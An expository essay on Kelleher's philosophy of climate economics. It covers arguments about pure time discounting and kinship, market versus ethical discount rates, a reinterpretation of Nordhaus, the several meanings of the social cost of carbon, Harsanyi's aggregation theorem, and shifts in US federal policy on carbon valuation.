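Parfit's second difficulty is that kinship would require the rate to fall over time. A grandchild is noticeably less closely related to us than a child is, but a descendant in the twenty-first generation is hardly less related to us than one in the twentieth. A constant rate does not reflect this. At 1.5 percent a year, the well-being of someone living 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,700 as much as ours. Mogensen does not think this difficulty refutes discounting for kinship, but it seems a good reason to doubt the constant rates that economists often use.

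Another problem is that most future people will not be our relatives in any significant sense. An American may care more about her grandchildren than about their grandchildren, but that gives her no reason to prefer a stranger in Dhaka in 2100 to one there in 2200. Mogensen accepts that this is an important limit on individual partiality, but suggests that it mostly disappears when we think of humanity as a single group deciding together about climate change, because people alive today are collectively closer to the next generation than to later ones.

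His case is most open to challenge here, because humanity rarely decides anything as a group and the social cost of carbon is often a tool for national governments. Greaves notes that those who would pay to reduce emissions are largely in relatively rich countries today, while those who would benefit are mainly in poorer countries or not yet born. For an American regulator, the relevant choice is often between Americans now and foreigners later, and kinship across generations has little bearing on that choice.

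Kelleher had earlier argued for a different kind of partiality, in which citizens owe one another special concern because they cooperate under shared rules. That might justify a government giving priority to its own people, but it is harder to see how it would lead to a steady yearly discount, since Americans born in 2150 will also live under rules that Americans make today.

### The case for a narrower ranking

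Kelleher ends the 2017 article with an argument against pure time preference that he states but does not defend. He thinks that, if sound, it would be decisive against the way much of welfare economics now uses pure time preference. The argument draws on a 2014 IPCC chapter, which Broome helped to write, that distinguishes value (how good an outcome is) from justice (what we owe to particular people). According to the chapter, economic methods are suited to measuring well-being but not to dealing with most questions of justice and rights.

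If economic methods are limited in this way, it makes sense to use a social welfare function only to rank outcomes by how good they are. Policymakers would then consider separately whether the present generation may do less than the best. The function would exclude agent-relative reasons, so they could not justify a positive ρ, although it could still include Stern's allowance for extinction.

The distinction is close to one that Broome (2013) himself draws in *The public and private morality of climate change*, between duties of justice and duties of goodness, which are duties to make the world better. He thinks justice matters more for individuals and goodness more for governments. Since governments are the main users of climate economics, this supports the narrower ranking. But it doesn't completely exclude partiality, because he says governments have a duty to make the world better for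 their own citizens.

Broome also objects to economists who think they can avoid ethics. When Stern published his review, Nordhaus and the economist Martin Weitzman accused him of imposing the values of a social planner or a "philosopher-king". In *Philosophy protects the climate*, Broome (2025) replies that when they recommended basing discount rates on market interest rates, they too were relying on an ethical theory, and a poor one in this context. Kelleher's distinction does not answer this criticism, because an economist who wants to include partiality in the ranking still has to argue for it, and cannot do so from interest rates alone.

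In a survey published a few weeks after Kelleher's article, Greaves takes a position closer to Broome's. She says it is natural to interpret the social welfare function as representing overall good. She sets aside rights and permissions to favor oneself, and considers this harmless because most moral theories agree that goodness matters. Kelleher could accept this as a choice about what to study, since he denies only that economists must make the same choice.

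There is a practical reason to make it anyway. Suppose economists raise ρ to allow for the present generation's interests, and a minister who doesn't realize this then weakens the policy again to spare today's taxpayers. Between them, they have counted the same consideration twice. This is less likely if the ranking covers only how good the outcomes are.

A wider ranking would not necessarily favor the present, either. The economist Partha Dasgupta argued that when we decide how much inequality between generations matters, we should consider our responsibility for causing it. If the ranking should include our ties to our children, it should also include the fact that our emissions will harm people who had no say in them, which is a reason to give the future more weight.

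## What has he argued about climate economics since 2017?

Kelleher's article on pure time preference concerned one term of the Ramsey formula. *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, published the same year (2017), is about the whole consumption discount rate (δ). Nordhaus had used a rate of roughly 6 percent and Stern 1.4 percent, so Nordhaus gave damage a century from now about a hundredth of the weight that Stern gave it. Kelleher asked how much of this disagreement was real.

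Economists usually follow Arrow and colleagues' 1995 distinction between two approaches to setting the discount rate. Prescriptivists such as Stern start from ethics, while descriptivists such as Nordhaus start from market interest rates and observed behavior. Kelleher points out that descriptivists do more than describe, because they also recommend policies. He instead distinguishes five approaches according to what economists want the rate for. He rejects two and finds the other three partly compatible.

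### Two arguments for market rates

One argument is that governments must consider opportunity cost, meaning what the same money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a climate project costs $100 now and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years, while markets pay 6 percent a year. The benefit is worth $2.95 today with yearly compounding, or about $2.50 with continuous compounding, which fits Kelleher's rounded figure. A government that invested the $100 would have about $34,000 after a century, so the project looks like a waste of money. It would look worthwhile only if the market rate were below about 2.3 percent.

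Kelleher thinks Broome's objection that the market rate reflects what investors receive and leaves out harm to everyone else is decisive. In a later chapter, *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, Kelleher gives the example of a paper company that pays its shareholders 7 percent a year while its pollution harms other people for decades. Most private investment adds to greenhouse gas emissions, and economists cannot correct the market rate for that harm until they know how to weigh damage at different times, which is what they wanted the discount rate for. They can instead count the lost returns as a cost of the project, as he had suggested in his review of Posner and Weisbach.

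Kelleher names another argument after the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams. A policy is a "potential Pareto improvement" if those who gain could compensate everyone who loses and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. To test a climate policy this way, economists compare what future people would pay for lower emissions with what people today would accept for cutting them. They use market interest rates to convert the future payments into today's money. The Interagency Working Group, which estimated the social cost of carbon for the Obama administration, gave this as a reason for relying mainly on market rates.

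Kelleher calls this approach "tremendously problematic". A gain to a rich person does not make up for a loss to a poor one just because the rich person could have paid compensation. Economists have also shown that their usual measures can favor a policy even when full compensation is impossible. Sometimes both a policy and its reversal are potential Pareto improvements, which makes the test a poor guide for a government choosing between them.

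### Different questions, different rates

The remaining approaches rank possible futures, but by different standards. Stern ranks them by how good they are and leaves questions of justice aside. Dasgupta, on Kelleher's reading, ranks them by everything that matters morally. Weitzman wanted a ranking based on the preferences of people alive today, which interest rates partly reveal. Someone could be interested in all three rankings and use a different discount rate for each, so Kelleher suspects that in many disputes about "the" discount rate, the two sides are answering different questions.

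This diagnosis is useful, but it does not remove the disagreement, because a government can adopt only one climate policy and the three rankings may favor different ones. Weitzman's complaint against Stern was also about whose values should guide policy. Kelleher sympathizes with philosophers who deny that people's borrowing and saving can settle what we owe to later generations. He thinks someone like Weitzman could best reply that economics isn't meant to answer that question.

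He developed this point with the climate economist Gernot Wagner in *Prescriptivism, risk aversion, and intertemporal substitution in climate economics* (2018). Kelleher and Wagner observe that economists are often willing to recommend policies but reluctant to let moral reasoning influence parameters such as ρ and η. They argue that descriptive analysis can inform policy but cannot determine it, so economists who exclude moral reasoning when setting these parameters should not present their results as recommendations.

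In the standard model, η measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Some economists instead use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate the two attitudes and sometimes bring market-based discount rates close to those that prescriptivists favor. Kelleher and Wagner argue that even a more accurate account of how people behave would not show how they ought to treat later generations.

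Economists may also be looking at the wrong behavior. The Interagency Working Group defended its highest discount rate, 5 percent, partly by noting that many people borrow on credit cards at high interest. Kelleher agrees with Stern that private decisions like these don't show how people acting together would judge their responsibilities to the future. Researchers could ask people directly, for example in focus groups, but he knew of no such work on a large enough scale to use in policy.

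### Rereading Nordhaus

Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change. In *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus* (2019), Kelleher writes that he knows of no moral philosopher who accepts Nordhaus's approach to discounting. He argues that it can still be reconciled with moral philosophers' approaches, because Nordhaus is asking a different question: how much would countries cut emissions, given their current priorities, if they could stop free riding on each other?

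To answer it, Nordhaus assumes that societies already invest as much as they want to in ordinary capital. If so, the market return, r, equals the return that they require:

r = ηg + ρ

Kelleher calls this the Ramsey rule, to distinguish it from the Ramsey formula. The formula gives the return that an investment must earn to count as an improvement under a particular ranking of futures. The rule holds only if society has already made every investment that would be an improvement under that ranking. Nordhaus observes r and g and chooses values of η and ρ that fit them, but many pairs fit. If r is 6 percent and g is 2 percent, he could choose an η of 2 and a ρ of 2 percent, or an η of 1 and a ρ of 4 percent. He puts the pair he chooses into a model of the economy and the climate to find the point at which cutting another ton of emissions would cost as much as the discounted damage it would prevent.

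Nordhaus calls the result "optimal", and in a 2013 book he put the optimal amount of warming at 2.8 degrees Celsius. Kelleher objects that a prediction of what countries would do does not show what they should do. Nordhaus had conceded this in a less famous paper, writing that without stronger ethical assumptions the model's optimum "has no compelling normative properties".

The reconciliation depends on separating two tasks. Nordhaus's method can help economists find the shared gains that Broome expected from removing the inefficiency of emissions, since market interest rates convert what future people would pay for a better climate into today's money. Economists then need ethics to decide how much each generation should have. In 2012, commenting on lectures by Broome, Nordhaus said that if he could go back twenty years, he would make a similar distinction between climate policy, which removes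 the inefficiency, and policy about distribution. Kelleher replies that someone who sets distribution aside cannot call one way of removing the inefficiency more "optimal" than another.

#### General equilibrium theory

This is in some tension with Kelleher's earlier rejection of the Goulder-Williams approach, which also converts future payments at market rates. His draft chapter *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024) offers a way to resolve this by placing Nordhaus in general equilibrium theory, the theory of how all markets in an economy settle together. The theory's only standard of success is Pareto efficiency, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

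People in 2100 cannot pay us to emit less, so a market is missing. If they could, we might emit less, borrow money to consume more now, and leave them the debt along with a better climate. When future people would pay more for a cut in emissions than we would accept to make it, some arrangement could benefit everyone. But a policy that passes a cost-benefit test is not necessarily such an arrangement. Kelleher can therefore reject the test and still use market rates to detect the inefficiency.

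This reading changes the meaning of ρ. In the general equilibrium version, the corresponding number measures how quickly people's concern for their descendants fades, and the formula only helps economists pick out one efficient outcome. An economist can report that people care less about their great-grandchildren than about their children without endorsing that attitude. Kelleher concludes that if Nordhaus is doing this, philosophers have spent decades on misplaced criticisms.

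It is uncertain whether Kelleher reads Nordhaus correctly. Nordhaus has described his model as a way to find the outcome of efficient markets, which supports Kelleher. But Nordhaus has also said that economists can use the model to compare how policies affect welfare, and he has defended his discount rate by appealing to opportunity cost, so philosophers had some reason to read him as they did. Kelleher himself suggested in 2017 that Nordhaus might be looking for potential Pareto improvements.

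Even on the new reading, Kelleher finds two gaps in Nordhaus's argument. The first is that Nordhaus never really defends his choice among the many efficient outcomes. He aims for the one that would result if the present generation had the right to pollute and the distribution of wealth between generations stayed as it is. If future people instead had a right to a clean atmosphere, we would have to pay them for our pollution, and that could be efficient too. The second gap is that Nordhaus recommends cutting emissions without the transfers of wealth that would compensate people today for the cost, so they lose out from a policy that could have benefited everyone.

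Kelleher's own account depends on the undefended assumption that we could take out a loan and legally require future generations to repay it. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, point out that no real market can move resources securely across centuries. This is also a problem for the opportunity cost argument, because no government can be sure that its successors will leave $100 invested until it becomes $34,000.

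### Four concepts with one name

Kelleher's book is about the number that these discount rates help to produce. In *From Theory to Trump*, he had already explained how the social cost of carbon (SCC) depends on a social welfare function, V. An economist scores the future we can expect without new climate policy. She then scores the same future with one more ton of carbon dioxide emitted now, and again with one dollar less of consumption now. The social cost of carbon is the loss from the ton divided by the loss from the dollar:

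SCC = [V(expected future) − V(one more ton)] / [V(expected future) − V(one dollar less)]

If the ton lowers the score by 100 points and the dollar lowers it by 2, the social cost of carbon is $50.

The number depends on the function. Using a recent climate model, Kemp and Van Doren calculated a cost of $279 a ton when ρ is 0.1 percent and η is 1, but $39 when ρ is 1 percent and η is 3. Some functions give no useful number. The economists Humberto Llavador, John Roemer and Joaquim Silvestre would rank futures roughly by how the worst-off generation fares. On that view, there is no point in adding up small harms to different generations.

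In *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025), Kelleher argues that economists use the term "social cost of carbon" for four concepts in two families. One family comes from social choice theory, in which economists rank outcomes from best to worst, and measures how much worse an extra ton of emissions makes the future. The other comes from general equilibrium theory and reflects what people would pay to avoid the harm. The same mathematics can produce a pair of concepts in each family. The pair probably matches a distinction in his earlier chapter between the harm a ton does on the path we expect and the harm it would do on the best path. The second equals the ideal carbon tax.

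#### Harsanyi's theorem

In the remarks that Zeringue published, Kelleher says the book as a whole argues that John Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem is the proper foundation for evaluative climate economics. The theorem is about risk. Suppose we value a gamble, both for each person and for society, by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that if two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good for society. Harsanyi proved that the value for society must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

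This gives economists a reason to add up people's utilities, which many of them do without argument. It does not determine the weights, so they need a further argument for giving people born in 2200 the same weight as us. Kelleher considers whether uncertainty about the future could justify pure time discounting, and returns to the subject in the chapter "Normative Abridgement and Pure Time Discounting". The title suggests a link to his 2017 argument that the case for a positive ρ depends on which moral considerations a ranking leaves out.

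Amartya Sen objected to the theorem on the grounds that utility in this technical sense represents how people rank gambles, and may not measure how well off they are. The economist Peter Diamond objected that the theorem leaves no room for fair chances. If two patients need the same kidney, would benefit equally and are weighted equally, the theorem implies that giving it to one of them outright is as good as tossing a coin. Kelleher's Covid-19 subcommittee preferred lotteries in similar cases. Kelleher could consistently accept the theorem as an account of how good outcomes are and treat fairness as a separate matter. The theorem in its original form also assumes a fixed group of people, whereas climate policy affects who is born, and Kelleher covers population in its own chapter.

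#### What the number leaves out

Kelleher argues that none of the four concepts captures everything that matters ethically in climate policy. A general equilibrium figure depends on who has wealth and who has the right to pollute, and efficiency does not show whether that wealth and those rights are fairly distributed. A social choice figure based only on how good outcomes are leaves out people's rights.

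Stern admitted that his ranking could not account for rights and justice, yet he concluded from it that strong action was "clearly warranted". Kelleher does not reject the conclusion, but he has criticized Stern for not explaining how an incomplete ranking could support it. The economists David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya had suggested dealing with the problem by first deciding what future people have a right to, and then choosing the policy that best satisfies the present generation's preferences while respecting those rights.

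### Advice to economists and governments

Despite these limits, Kelleher thinks governments should use some versions of the social cost of carbon. In 2008, a US appeals court ruled that federal agencies had to put a value on cutting carbon emissions, because that value is "certainly not zero". The Obama administration's last central estimate was $51 a ton. The first Trump administration cut this to $1 by counting only damage within the United States and using a discount rate of 7 percent.

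Kelleher called the 7 percent rate a significant mistake in both economics and ethics. The rate is the average return on private investment, so using it relies on the opportunity cost argument that he had rejected. The administration took the rate from the White House budget office's 2003 guidance. Even in that guidance, officials acknowledged that it is better to count lost returns as a cost.

After Joe Biden took office, Kelleher and eight co-authors advised the new administration in a *Nature* article, *Eight priorities for calculating the social cost of carbon* (Wagner, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021). They recommended reversing Trump's changes, which would bring the social cost of carbon back to about $50, and pointed out that more than 85 percent of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States occurs abroad. They also suggested giving more weight to poor people's losses, since losing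 $1,000 could make a poor person homeless. But they warned that the figure suits small changes, such as emissions rules for one industry, and not a carbon tax meant to bring a whole economy to net zero.

The advice is more pragmatic than Kelleher's own work. The nine authors proposed starting with a 3 percent rate from existing federal guidance, and asked officials to draw on ethical arguments "whenever permitted". In 2023 the Biden administration raised its estimate to $190, mainly by lowering the discount rate to 2 percent, according to Kemp and Van Doren. Falling returns on government bonds justified the lower rate, so officials could adopt it without taking a position on what we owe future generations.

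That May, Kelleher spoke to the Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates climate damage. Its members had endorsed the veil of ignorance, the idea that we should choose as if we did not know who we would turn out to be. In his abstract for *Social Costs of Carbon and the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), Kelleher said he would try to persuade them to adopt a better framework that still gave them everything they wanted, which was a single basis for discounting, for giving extra weight to poor people's losses and for dealing with risk. He did not name the framework in the abstract, but it was probably Harsanyi's theorem, which does not require a veil.

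In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14154, directing federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations. This went further than his first-term policy, under which officials kept a low figure. Kelleher had thought they did so because they feared a court would require one. Kemp and Van Doren still treated the order as current policy in the winter of 2025–26.

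They oppose dismissing the number, but also presenting it as pure science, because every estimate depends on ethical judgments. They conclude that, from an economic perspective, any discount rate is as legitimate as any other. Kelleher's work gives a reason to doubt this. Economists may be unable to settle what we owe to future generations, but they can identify bad arguments for a rate, such as one that counts a paper company's profits but ignores its pollution.
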